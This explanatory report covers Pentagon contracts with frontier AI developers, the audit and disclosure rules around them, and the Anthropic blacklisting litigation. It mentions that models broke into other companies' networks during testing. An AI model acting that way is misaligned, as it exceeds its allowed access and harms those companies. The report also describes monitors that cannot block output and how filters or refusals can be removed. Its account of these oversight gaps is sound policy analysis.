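# Frontier AI companies' defense and intelligence contracts, and who oversees the models that result

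## The contracts, the models and the three kinds of oversight

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. In 2025 the US Department of Defense signed agreements with four of them: OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, which makes Gemini; and xAI, which makes Grok. The companies agreed to build prototypes for work that ranges from logistics and intelligence analysis to combat, and in 2026 the Pentagon extended the effort to networks that carry secret information. (The administration has called the department the Department of War since September 2025, so court papers and company statements often use that name. "The Pentagon" is the same body.)

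The military does not always receive the model that the public uses. A "government version" may be an unchanged public model, one with loosened refusals or safeguards, one trained further on government data, or a new model trained from scratch for government. Outsiders can at least try a public model and read what the developer publishes about its tests. They cannot try a model that runs on a classified network, so outside oversight depends mostly on rules that require someone to report or check.

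### From company bans to classified networks

OpenAI's terms of service prohibited "military and warfare" uses until 2024. In 2025, Google dropped its rule against using its AI for surveillance or for technologies whose main purpose is to injure people. Both companies could lift these bans because they had imposed them on themselves. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* describes both changes in its account of contract documents that the outlet obtained through a lawsuit. Anthropic wrote a separate usage policy (a developer's rules on what customers may do with its models) for defense customers. By January 2026, it allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

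The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded contracts to OpenAI in June 2025 and to Anthropic, Google and xAI in July, each with a ceiling of $200 million (CDAO, 2025). The office would spend the full $800 million only if it took up every option in all four contracts (Breaking Defense, *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief*). That fall the department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude, and Anthropic refused to give up its last two restrictions. On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared it a supply chain risk, a label that Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems. OpenAI reached a deal for classified networks the same day. On May 1 the Pentagon announced classified-network agreements with SpaceX (by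 then the owner of xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. In September Under Secretary Emil Michael said that about 90% of the classified work had moved off Anthropic's models and that the rest would follow within the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). A federal district court in California ruled for Anthropic in August, but a month later the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld the blacklisting under a different statute by two votes to one. Anthropic filed a petition on October 13, and in late November Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) judged that the full court would probably rehear the case. As of December 2026, Anthropic is still fighting its exclusion.

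### What a contract can change in a model

A language model consists of weights, which are a very long list of numbers, and a program that uses them to turn input text into output text. Developers set the weights by training. In pretraining, they run an enormous amount of text through the model and repeatedly adjust the weights so that it gets better at predicting the next fragment of text. In fine-tuning, they adjust existing weights further, using a smaller, chosen set of examples or scores for the model's own answers. For example, a developer could fine-tune a model on intelligence reports so that it learns their vocabulary and format. Fine-tuning produces a new set of weights, often using a tiny fraction of the computation that pretraining took, so a law that applies only above a certain amount of computation may not cover the fine-tuned model.

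The developer also trains the model to refuse certain requests. The tendency to refuse is stored in the weights, although written instructions placed before the user's prompt can also shift it. Filters are separate programs, often called classifiers, that scan prompts and answers and flag or block some of them. An engineer can switch off a filter without changing the model, whereas removing a refusal through training changes the weights.

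Government customers care about how often models refuse requests. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial Claude, found that the model refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic worked with its partners and the agency to fix the problem. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes records in which the Pentagon sought "minimal refusal rates" from OpenAI. The department and the company both said that the papers were drafts and that the final contract has no such provision.

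Filters differ a good deal between suppliers. The best evidence on Anthropic is the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), because the judge relied on facts that two hostile parties did not dispute. Claude Gov, Anthropic's line of models for national security customers, runs with a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt. The monitor cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. OpenAI describes nearly the reverse for its classified work in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The company says that it runs and updates its own classifiers on a cloud-only deployment and keeps security-cleared staff involved. But it is defending a deal that its chief executive called "definitely rushed," and outsiders have little to check its account against. In the copy of the amended contract that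 The Intercept obtained, the government had blacked out an entire section on "System Oversight."

A deployed model does not keep learning on its own. The judge in California found that Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a Claude model once it is running on Pentagon systems, and that an update means training a new model to replace the old one. New weights therefore arrive as a distinct version on a particular date, and a rule could require a report or a test then, though a change to a filter offers no such obvious occasion.

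### Networks, impact levels and national security systems

The Pentagon keeps unclassified traffic on NIPRNet (the Non-Secure Internet Protocol Router Network) and secret traffic on SIPRNet (the Secret Internet Protocol Router Network). It also assigns cloud services impact levels based on the sensitivity of the data they may hold. The DoD CIO's *Cloud Security Playbook* (2025) lists four levels, and Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) describes "Impact Level 7" as a semi-official term for systems above those.

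| Impact level | What the cloud service may hold |
|---|---|
| 2 | Unclassified information that needs no special controls |
| 4 | Controlled unclassified information |
| 5 | Controlled unclassified information that needs extra protection, including unclassified national security systems |
| 6 | Classified information up to Secret |
| 7 (semi-official) | The most highly classified systems |

GenAI.mil, the platform that the Pentagon opened to its general workforce in December 2025, is unclassified. ChatGPT and Grok joined Gemini there at the end of August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The May 2026 agreements are for the classified Levels 6 and 7.

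A cloud service needs an authorization at the right level before it may hold military data, and outsiders take part in the process. An accredited private assessor examines the security of an unclassified service, government reviewers check the assessor's work, and an official responsible for the particular military system then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. Claude received authorization for Levels 4 and 5 in June 2025. But the assessor examines whether the service protects data and networks. DISA's *Cloud Service Provider SRG* (2025), the security guide that the Defense Information Systems Agency maintains, bases its requirements on the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. An assessor could complete the examination and still know almost nothing about what data the model was trained on or whether it could help someone build a weapon.

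Whether civilian rules apply often depends on a different category, the national security system. NIST's *national security system*, a glossary entry from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, reproduces the statutory definition. It covers information systems used or operated by an agency, or by a contractor or other organization on the agency's behalf. Such a system qualifies if it involves intelligence activities, cryptology for national security, command and control of military forces, or equipment integral to a weapon, or if it is critical to the direct fulfillment of military or intelligence missions. It also qualifies if it is under procedures for classified information at all times. Routine payroll, finance, logistics and personnel systems, including the Pentagon's, do not count as mission-critical.

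Any classified system is thus a national security system, but an unclassified system can be one too, which is why Impact Level 5 mentions unclassified national security systems. The label applies to the system, not to the model inside it, so the same weights could be used in a national security system on one network and in an ordinary office system on another.

The definition is less clear about the computers on which a developer fine-tunes a model for the Pentagon, before any soldier has used it. It does not mention training, and the answer depends largely on how the words "on behalf of an agency" are read. If the training data are classified, the secrecy test makes the case for including those computers much stronger. The case looks weak if the developer trains on unclassified material in its own data center and plans to sell the result to several customers.

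### Who could oversee the result

Civilian reporting laws are designed to get information from companies to regulators or the public. California and New York have passed laws that put duties on large frontier developers, and the European Union has its AI Act. Some of these duties begin at a threshold of training computation, often set at 10^26 operations. Many civilian rules also exclude national security systems or military purposes, and the exact wording of an exclusion can decide whether the law covers a government version of a model. Federal policy has been more improvised. In August 2026, Tucker reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that the White House was working with companies on secret safety measures and that lawmakers had attacked the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc."

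Developers also set their own rules. A usage policy governs customers, and a safety framework is the developer's published procedure for testing models for catastrophic risk and deciding on safeguards. A company can apply either to a government version of a model or write an exception. Usage policies can also be hard to enforce. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic's usage policy for Pentagon work was purely contractual, and that the company had no technical means of enforcing it and could not directly see what the department did with Claude. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they report on the risks of their own products, and that independent assessment would serve the public better. Her objection is strong here because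 the company that would report a problem is also selling the model.

The remaining candidate is the government's internal rules. One is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons, which OpenAI quotes in its contract language as a source of testing requirements for AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems. Models also undergo routine testing before deployment. Each time Anthropic supplied a new Claude model, the cloud providers and the department ran security tests and their own evaluations, giving the model prompts that resembled real work and comparing its answers with baselines and human responses. Anthropic neither carried out nor supervised this testing. Independence from the developer has some value, but the testers were the customer and the companies hosting the model for it. A check by someone with no part in the deal would have to come from elsewhere in government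 or from outside government.

Each of these rules can apply to the model (what the developer trained and how anyone tested it) or to its use (what people ask it to do), and a rule can easily cover one and miss the other. Anthropic's two restrictions concerned use, and their wording would have been the same if the company had retrained Claude on intercepted messages. A developer could fully comply with a law that makes it publish test results for a new model without anyone learning which targets an officer asked the model to rank. Cloud authorization covers neither the model nor its use in any depth.

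The companies and the Pentagon each know only part of how the models are made and used. When Bloomberg News asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the US military had used his company's tools in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he replied that he did not know. On the Pentagon's side, Michael complained in a March 2026 memorandum arguing for the blacklisting that the department would have to operate a "black box." The government later conceded that Claude is no riskier in this respect than other models, but all of them are opaque to a buyer, who can test how a model behaves without finding out how the developer made it.

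The people who know something include the cloud companies and contractors, such as the software firm Palantir, that deliver the models to military users. State regulators, members of Congress, European officials and the public are not among them unless a rule requires that they be told. Different rules, or none, may apply to switching off a filter, fine-tuning a model on government data and training a model from scratch. When a contract changes a model, whom outside the contract must the developer or the Pentagon tell?

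## What the 2025 Pentagon agreements require

Besides building prototypes, the four companies agreed to exchange information with the Pentagon, and Anthropic announced that it would fine-tune its prototypes on military data. The law governing the agreements lets Congress's auditor examine company records in some circumstances, but it does not require anyone to report when a company changes a model.

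### The parties and the money

For each company, the Pentagon used an other transaction agreement, a contract form for prototypes that is exempt from most federal procurement rules. Anthropic signed in its own name, OpenAI and Google signed through their public-sector companies, and xAI's award went to AIQ Phase LLC.

| Company | Party to the agreement | Agreement number | Start | End | Money obligated |
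|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI Public Sector LLC | HQ0883-25-9-0012 | June 16, 2025 | June 15, 2027 | $1,999,999 |
| Google | Google Public Sector LLC | HQ0883-25-9-0013 | July 15, 2025 | July 14, 2027 | $1,999,998 |
| Anthropic | Anthropic PBC | HQ0883-25-9-0014 | July 15, 2025 | July 14, 2027 | $1,999,998 |
| xAI | AIQ Phase LLC | HQ0883-25-9-0015 | July 15, 2025 | July 14, 2027 | $1,999,998 |

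These entries come from four pages about the agreements on HigherGov, a commercial database of federal awards: *HQ08832590012*, *HQ08832590013*, *HQ08832590014* and *HQ08832590015*. The OpenAI page covers changes up to March 31, 2026, including a one-year extension. The other three pages date from August 2025 and could be missing later payments.

Each agreement has a ceiling of $200 million, but at signing the Pentagon legally committed to pay only $1,999,998 on each, or about $8 million for all four. The other 99% of the ceiling depends on whether the Pentagon orders more work. HigherGov lists the potential value of each agreement as about $2 million rather than $200 million.

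These figures don't make clear what the Pentagon pays for the models it uses. At the end of March 2026, a month after OpenAI agreed to put its models on classified networks, the recorded total for its agreement had risen by one dollar. The Pentagon may be paying for the classified work through a cloud company, another contract or a secret budget, or it may not have paid yet.

Poulson's *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* reports that the military's cyberwarfare command committed $3.5 million to OpenAI in a much less publicized deal. That is about 75% more than the Pentagon had committed under the agreement that the press valued at $200 million. HigherGov's *HB00012690001* describes the October 2025 award as "AI platform training," which probably means lessons for staff rather than the training of a model, since the award carries a product code from the education category.

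Nobody noticed partly because other transactions do not appear on USASpending.gov, the main public website for federal spending. Poulson also reports that the older procurement database, which did list them, began redirecting visitors in late February 2026 to a site that requires an account. An outsider who wants to know which companies are building military prototypes therefore has to know where to look, and even then will find only a price and a one-line description.

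### How an other transaction works

The legal authority for these agreements is section 4022 of title 10 (U.S. Code, *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects*). Congress enacted it in 2015 and two years later told the Pentagon to prefer such agreements for prototyping where appropriate. PolicyRisk's updated copy, *Authority of the Department of Defense to Carry Out Certain Prototype Projects*, shows that the 2025 defense act changed only a spelling, so the rules described here were still in force in September 2026. They may change, because the U.S. House of Representatives' *National Defense Authorization Act For Fiscal Year 2027* has a section titled "Amendment to Other Transaction Authority."

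The agreement must be for a prototype project, which under the statute includes "a pilot or novel application of commercial technologies for defense purposes." A company could meet this requirement by delivering its public model with the same weights if the military application was new, so outsiders can't tell from the word "prototype" whether the company will train anything.

The project must also meet one of four conditions on who takes part or who pays. One is that outside sources cover a third of the cost, and another is that a "nontraditional defense contractor" plays a significant part. HigherGov lists all four agreements under nontraditional participation and reports no outside funding for any of them. A nontraditional contractor doesn't have to be small, and HigherGov classes all four contractors as large businesses.

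Once a project qualifies, the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for government purchasing, does not apply. Nextgov's *NDAA* (2026) notes that companies can then negotiate many of the terms, including intellectual property and data rights. If a company fine-tunes a model on Pentagon data, the agreement itself has to specify who owns the new weights and whether the company may reuse what it learned in its commercial products.

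The agreements are also exempt from the federal cost accounting standards, which govern how contractors assign their costs to government work. These companies might have been exempt anyway, because Greenberg Traurig's *FY 2026 NDAA*, a law firm's summary of the latest defense act, lists a general exemption for nontraditional contractors. Exempting the agreements does little to weaken oversight of the models, since cost accounting would at best reveal how much a training run cost.

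Procurement ethics law still applies, and the Pentagon must still use competition "to the maximum extent practicable." Officials must approve larger agreements in writing, and the expected cost determines how senior the approving official must be.

| Agreement and expected cost, including all options | Who must approve in writing | Notice to the congressional defense committees |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype, up to $100 million | No special approval under section 4022 | None |
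| Prototype, over $100 million and up to $500 million | Head of the contracting activity | None |
| Prototype, over $500 million | Senior procurement executive | At least 30 days before |
| Follow-on production, over $100 million | One of several senior acquisition officials | When the official uses the authority |

(For a few agencies, such as the Defense Innovation Unit, the director gives the approval for prototypes.)

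An agreement worth up to $200 million needs approval from the head of the contracting activity, the official in charge of the buying office, but does not require notice to Congress. That official must find that the project meets the conditions on participation and that using this authority is essential to the project's success. Until December 2024, when Congress changed the rule, approval had to come from the senior procurement executive, a higher-ranking official.

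A single $800 million agreement with all four companies would have required 30 days' notice to the defense committees. However, the statute applies its thresholds to "a transaction" and has no rule for adding related agreements together, so the Pentagon could commit to a program of up to $800 million without telling Congress under this section. There is no sign that it split the work to avoid the notice, and separate agreements are the obvious way to hire four competitors.

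### When Congress's auditor can look

The audit clause gives outsiders their best means of oversight. If an agreement provides for payments of more than $5 million, it must normally let the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit agency, examine the records of any party and of anyone else who takes part in the work. The general rule is not limited to financial records, so it could plausibly cover training logs and test results. But the Comptroller General has to decide to examine them, and no one has to notify the agency when a company retrains a model.

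The $5 million rule may not cover these agreements. Congress based the approval thresholds on the expected cost "including all options," but the audit rule lacks those words and refers to an agreement that "provides for payments in a total amount in excess of $5,000,000." The Pentagon could argue that an agreement with $2 million committed does not yet provide for more than that. The case that the rule applies seems stronger if the agreement already sets the terms for up to $200 million of work, and weaker if the Pentagon would have to negotiate each further payment from scratch.

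The clause is not mandatory for a party that, in the previous year, signed no other agreement giving the government audit rights. If the party's only government deals that year were cooperative agreements or other transactions, the Comptroller General can examine only the types of records that those deals let the government examine.

The choice of signatory matters somewhat, because AIQ Phase LLC would be exempt if it had no earlier agreement of this kind. xAI might still have to open its records, since the rule covers any entity that participates in the work, but whether an exception applied would then depend on xAI's own history.

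The head of the contracting activity, who approves agreements of this size, can also waive the clause in the public interest after notifying Congress and the Comptroller General. Even without a waiver, the right to examine records ends three years after the final payment.

### From prototype to production

If a prototype succeeds, the Pentagon can give the company a production contract without holding another competition, provided it originally chose the company competitively. HigherGov lists all four agreements as competed. The Pentagon decides whether the prototype succeeded. The statute sets no test that a model must pass and gives no one outside the Pentagon a role in the decision.

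If a production award is expected to cost more than $100 million, a senior official must find that it is essential to "critical national security objectives" and notify the congressional defense committees. Emil Michael, who argued for blacklisting Anthropic, is one of the officials who can do this, as Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. The notice must include the official's findings, which cover the project's eligibility and importance but not how the model behaves.

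OpenAI and the Pentagon amended their prototype agreement to provide for use of the company's models on classified networks. Section 4022 has no separate notice rule for amendments, so it did not require the Pentagon to tell Congress about this change as long as the expected cost stayed at or below $500 million.

Section 4022 governs acquisition, so it would be odd to expect it to regulate AI training. But critics of military AI want oversight beyond acquisition. The Brennan Center's *Business of Military AI* argues that rules and oversight throughout acquisition, training, refinement and deployment can decide whether a program succeeds. For the last three stages, the rules and oversight depend entirely on what the parties wrote into the agreements.

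### What the companies agreed to do

The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages of contract documents, many of them heavily redacted, and its account is the most detailed public description of the tasks. Most tasks concern advice or the use of models, but a few could change the models themselves.

| Task | What it involves | Does it touch training? |
|---|---|---|
| Use cases | Finding military work that suits a model and designing a prototype for it | Only if the company fine-tunes the prototype |
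| Policy and tabletop exercises | Company engineers and policy experts act out scenarios with officials | No |
| Risk forecasting | Predicting dangers from coming models | No |
| Briefings and seminars | Explaining model performance, applications and responsible use | No |
| Information sharing | Exchanging test data, mission briefings and strategic advice | Possibly |
| "Iterative refinement" | Improving models for military problems | Probably |
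| Embedded engineers (OpenAI, 2026) | Helping military staff install and use the system | Mainly use |

The work on use cases may or may not involve changing a model's weights. When the CDAO announced the awards, it described the goal as "agentic AI workflows," in which a model carries out a series of steps with software tools. Engineers can build such a workflow around a model without changing its weights. In the complaint that opened its lawsuit against the Pentagon, Anthropic (2026) said that under its agreement it would scope and develop use cases and "eventually" design a prototype service for the department. Anthropic reported that it had worked on the scoping but did not mention a finished prototype.

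Anthropic's announcement of the award is the clearest evidence that the agreements were also meant to produce new model weights. Anthropic wrote that it would work with the department to find promising uses, then develop "working prototypes fine-tuned on DOD data." Although this was a plan, and the company had a commercial reason to make the partnership sound ambitious, it is a specific technical promise.

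The complaint also mentions a Claude model fine-tuned for classified networks. Anthropic clearly fine-tuned a model for this kind of customer, but there is no public proof that it did so under the $200 million 2025 agreement. When Anthropic announced the award, it said that national security agencies were already using its Claude Gov models, and it had been supplying classified systems through other contractors since 2024.

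The phrase "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" appears in all four companies' papers, with intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems as examples of where it would help. Taken literally, it means that the models change in response to what the military learns. But the phrase expresses a hope about what the collaboration would achieve, and a company could satisfy it without making a special military model. It could, for instance, use the Pentagon's feedback when it trains its next commercial model. In that case the contract would have influenced a model that the public uses, and there would be no separate government version to report. (OpenAI's papers have a further task on testing and refining models for national security work.)

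The information-sharing provision raises a similar problem. The Pentagon could give the companies "benchmarks datasets for DoD use cases," along with briefings on its missions and threats. A benchmark is a set of test questions with a way of scoring the answers. A developer can use one only to measure a model, or can train the model on similar material to raise its scores. The papers state that the briefings should inform the "development / release of technologies," which could include training.

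The companies also agreed to brief the Pentagon on how their models performed and where the technology was heading, and to comment on its plans for adopting AI. Google was to cover US adversaries' AI tactics, in both classified and unclassified meetings. This information is useful to a military that does not build such models itself, but the companies have a financial interest in their advice on adopting AI because they also sell it to the Pentagon.

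Of the contracts' requirements, risk forecasting is the closest to a safety report. The contracts' rationale is that frontier companies know what is coming next and can help the Pentagon "avoid strategic surprise." Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told The Intercept that the companies' forecasts so far have offered little evidence and have favored speculative dangers that make the companies look good. She also doubts that the companies are fit to do this work, because OpenAI and Anthropic had recently disclosed that their models broke into other companies' networks during testing.

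Either side can cite those break-ins. They show that the companies controlled their models poorly, but the public knows about the break-ins because the companies disclosed them. The more basic limitation is that the forecasts cover "subsequent" models and go to the customer. A company could deliver excellent forecasts every quarter without telling anyone how it had altered the model already running on the Pentagon's network.

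The companies' public descriptions of the work were milder than the contract language. OpenAI's announcement, quoted by Breaking Defense (2025), described helping government workers cut through red tape and paperwork. It also promised that every use would follow the company's usage policies, but that promise does not cover training.

### What the amendments added and what the government blacked out

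The Intercept found that versions of the agreements from after 2025 listed additional deliverables that the companies had to supply. The government blacked out the descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality, so outsiders cannot tell whether the Pentagon asked for more seminars or for a newly trained model.

OpenAI's documents show the most change, but they are not a fully reliable record of the final terms. On February 6, 2026, OpenAI and the government signed a document agreeing to an expanded version of the contract, called P00003. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed to Biddle that the released text was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation within hours. Days later, the lawyer promised the correct document but gave no date.

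The February 27 amendment, which covers classified networks, provides for OpenAI engineers to work inside the military. They can work in "warfighting support settings," including the combatant commands that run operations in a region. Their stated job is to help government employees set up and use the system, but they would also see how the model performs on real missions and could take lessons back to the people who train it, as far as secrecy rules allow. They would be among the few people able to notice a problem, though they work for OpenAI, which sells the system.

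The same amendment contains the blacked-out "System Oversight" section. The title could refer to OpenAI's monitoring of its own model, which the company has described publicly. It could equally refer to the Pentagon's supervision of its users, or to a requirement that a human review the model's output. Only the first would give OpenAI a continuing role, and none would necessarily involve anyone who is not a party to the contract.

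The Intercept found no such section in the xAI or Google papers. The comparison is uneven, because OpenAI's section appeared in its amendment for classified networks and the government had not yet released the equivalent documents for the other companies. Its absence from these papers therefore doesn't establish that xAI and Google agreed to less oversight. The papers do show that both companies could sign the 2025 prototype agreements, and at least some changes to them, without a section under that heading.

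Some material from 2025 could stay secret until 2030, because the statute on which section 4022 builds exempts certain information from public-records requests for five years (GovInfo). Members of Congress have learned little more than reporters. Senator Elizabeth Warren complained in her July 2026 *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* that the Pentagon had expanded AI on classified systems while giving "virtually no details regarding contractual specifics." She had already written to the department in March about its use of AI.

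## The 2026 move to classified networks and the dispute over limits on use

In early March 2026, Claude was still the only large language model running on the Pentagon's classified networks, according to *A Tale of Three Contracts* by the blogger thezvi. OpenAI and xAI had signed contracts for the same work, but their models weren't ready. By September the military had stopped using Claude in the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that helps it choose targets, and Vincent reported that the system's users were trying ChatGPT and Grok. The switch began with a contract term that the Pentagon wanted from every AI supplier and Anthropic refused to sign.

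### The demand for "any lawful use"

Hegseth issued the department's AI strategy on January 9, 2026. Its passage on responsible AI is headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism." According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, he ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into every department contract for AI services. Senator Warren wrote in letters released in March that the strategy also rules out "usage policy constraints" (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). The Pentagon had already demanded "any lawful use" terms from Anthropic in the fall of 2025, while the two discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The strategy extended this demand to all suppliers, and Warren wrote that the companies then had to renegotiate contracts they had already signed.

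A usage policy can forbid legal uses. An all-lawful-uses term removes those restrictions and leaves only the law, which the Pentagon's own lawyers interpret first. The difference is largest where the law is permissive. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army whom thezvi quotes, points out that intelligence agencies can already search commercial databases for information about Americans, and he expects language models to make such searches far more powerful.

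### What Anthropic refused

Amodei and Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language from December 4, 2025 to March 4, 2026. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, one on mass surveillance of Americans and one on lethal autonomous warfare, for quite different reasons.

Anthropic objected to surveillance mainly because it believed that AI makes new kinds possible that Congress did not have in mind when it wrote existing law. It also worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. On weapons, the company argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough and that mistakes would be grave. A better model could resolve the objection about weapons but would not fix a gap in surveillance law.

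The two sides may have come close to a deal. Thezvi reports that they had probably found acceptable wording on weapons, and that Anthropic offered late in the talks to allow work under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which governs foreign intelligence collection inside the United States. In return, Claude would not have to analyze large amounts of third-party and public data about Americans. The Pentagon insisted on that analysis. Thezvi relies partly on private sources, and his description of how Anthropic monitored Claude Gov conflicts with facts that the California court later found undisputed. But Warren's letter, which cites reporting by The Atlantic, also identifies bulk commercial data as the issue the two sides could not agree on.

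Another obstacle was the phrase "as appropriate." Michael proposed that the department would "monitor and retain the ability to override or disable the AI system" as appropriate. Anthropic's lawyers thought that this would let the Pentagon avoid the commitment, since the Pentagon would decide what was appropriate.

### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon argued that elected leaders and their officers should decide how to use force within the law, and that a supplier with a list of forbidden missions gains some control over those decisions without answering to voters. Michael called this an "operational veto." As an example, he told the court that at a meeting on December 4, Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its red lines. Anthropic was offering flexibility, but an officer could reasonably dread having to call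 a software company in the middle of an operation.

Thayer (2026) makes a similar argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration. He objects to the "operational uncertainty" that results when a vendor of critical AI reserves control over lawful military uses, but accepts that a company may decline the government's business.

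Amodei agreed publicly that the department makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another vendor. The command argument is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, and neither court questioned its right to do so, but the argument doesn't explain why the Pentagon also had to punish Anthropic.

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. According to an account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities," called Anthropic's concerns understandable and said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the department, its partners or any other agency. Or he would use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply the military. Warren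 called the threats contradictory, since the label would mean Claude was a danger to national security and using the Act would mean it was essential.

After Anthropic refused, Hegseth carried out the first threat. He announced on X that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed such a ban. On March 4, the day Anthropic received formal notice of its designation, Michael emailed the company about its latest contract draft: "I think we are very close here."

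### Two statutes and two courts

The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two laws with similar purposes but different wording. Anthropic had to challenge each in a different court.

| | Title 10, section 3252 | Title 41, section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defense authorization act for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
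| Conduct that counts | Sabotaging a national security system, maliciously adding a function or otherwise subverting the system | Sabotaging a product, maliciously adding a function, extracting data or otherwise manipulating the product |
| Court | US District Court for the Northern District of California | US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling in 2026 | August 27, for Anthropic | September 25, for the Pentagon, 2–1 |

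Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism, and the Fifth Amendment by failing to give it prior notice. She also found that section 3252 did not cover Anthropic's conduct, because Congress aimed the statute at covert acts such as planting malicious code, and Anthropic had openly refused a contract term.

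Lin also found that the Pentagon had broken the statute's procedures. Before using section 3252, the secretary must determine that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and must tell congressional committees which ones he considered. Hegseth sent the committees six identical letters that did not discuss any such measures. The department's rules also require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote the assessment instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic.

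The ruling protects Anthropic from punishment, but it does not require the Pentagon to accept the two restrictions. Lin left the Pentagon free to drop Claude through ordinary procurement and did not decide whether the restrictions were sensible. She rejected a claim that the President had exceeded his authority by telling agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, but she found that the agencies had acted unlawfully in carrying out the order.

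The D.C. Circuit has also ruled, reaching the opposite result under the 2018 law. In April, the court had already refused to suspend that designation while it considered the case. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a litigation database entry, quotes the judges as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial management of military AI during a war. The judges heard argument on May 19.

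Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao held that the 2018 law does not require a bad motive. They wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it," as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). They also read the definition's verbs broadly. To "manipulate" a product can mean to arrange or control it skillfully, and to "deny" its function can mean to decline to allow something, according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court.

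Anthropic had argued that it had no back door or kill switch. The majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behavior when it trains each new version, and that the department cannot use systems "trapped in amber." In a March 17 declaration supporting the Pentagon's case, Michael had warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, but a week later he discussed only the danger from model updates.

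The Pentagon argued in court that a developer can change a military model by retraining it, and that the customer might not notice. This worry applies equally to OpenAI, Google and xAI. Lin observed that many defense software vendors could slip unwanted functions into an update. The Pentagon responded by excluding one developer, which does not help anyone see how the others retrain their models.

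The courts also disagreed about why the Pentagon acted. The D.C. Circuit concluded that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. The February 24 ultimatum fits that reading because it was about a contract term. But Hegseth's announcement accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling." The government also told Lin that it feared Anthropic might secretly alter Claude whatever the contract said, so accepting the term might not have prevented the exclusion. Lin's explanation accounts for more of the evidence, though the D.C. Circuit gave the department more deference on national security.

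The majority found that any error in the notice was harmless. The Pentagon sent Anthropic its supporting materials on March 19, the company responded, and Hegseth refused to reconsider on June 3.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read the 2018 law as covering subversive acts carried out by deception, and she thought the majority's reading would leave Anthropic's replacement with a choice: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat."

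Both rulings can stand because they rest on different statutes, and the D.C. Circuit said that it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower one. Either designation is enough to keep Claude off the Pentagon's networks, so the D.C. Circuit's ruling is the one that matters there. Anthropic argues in its petition for a rehearing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The petition was still pending on November 20. Morse predicts a rehearing, based on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings in favor of the executive.

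### What OpenAI's clauses allow

OpenAI started negotiating on Wednesday, February 25, and signed the contract that Friday. It published parts of the contract the next day and more of it on March 2, but neither side has published the full text. The excerpts show the terms a company can get from the Pentagon while accepting its demand.

Under the opening terms of the contract that OpenAI describes, the department "may use the AI System for all lawful purposes," provided that the use is "consistent with applicable law, operational requirements, and well-established safety and oversight protocols." The condition about applicable law repeats the requirement that the use be lawful. The military sets its own operational requirements, and the published text does not identify the protocols. This permission is about as broad as the one Hegseth demanded in January.

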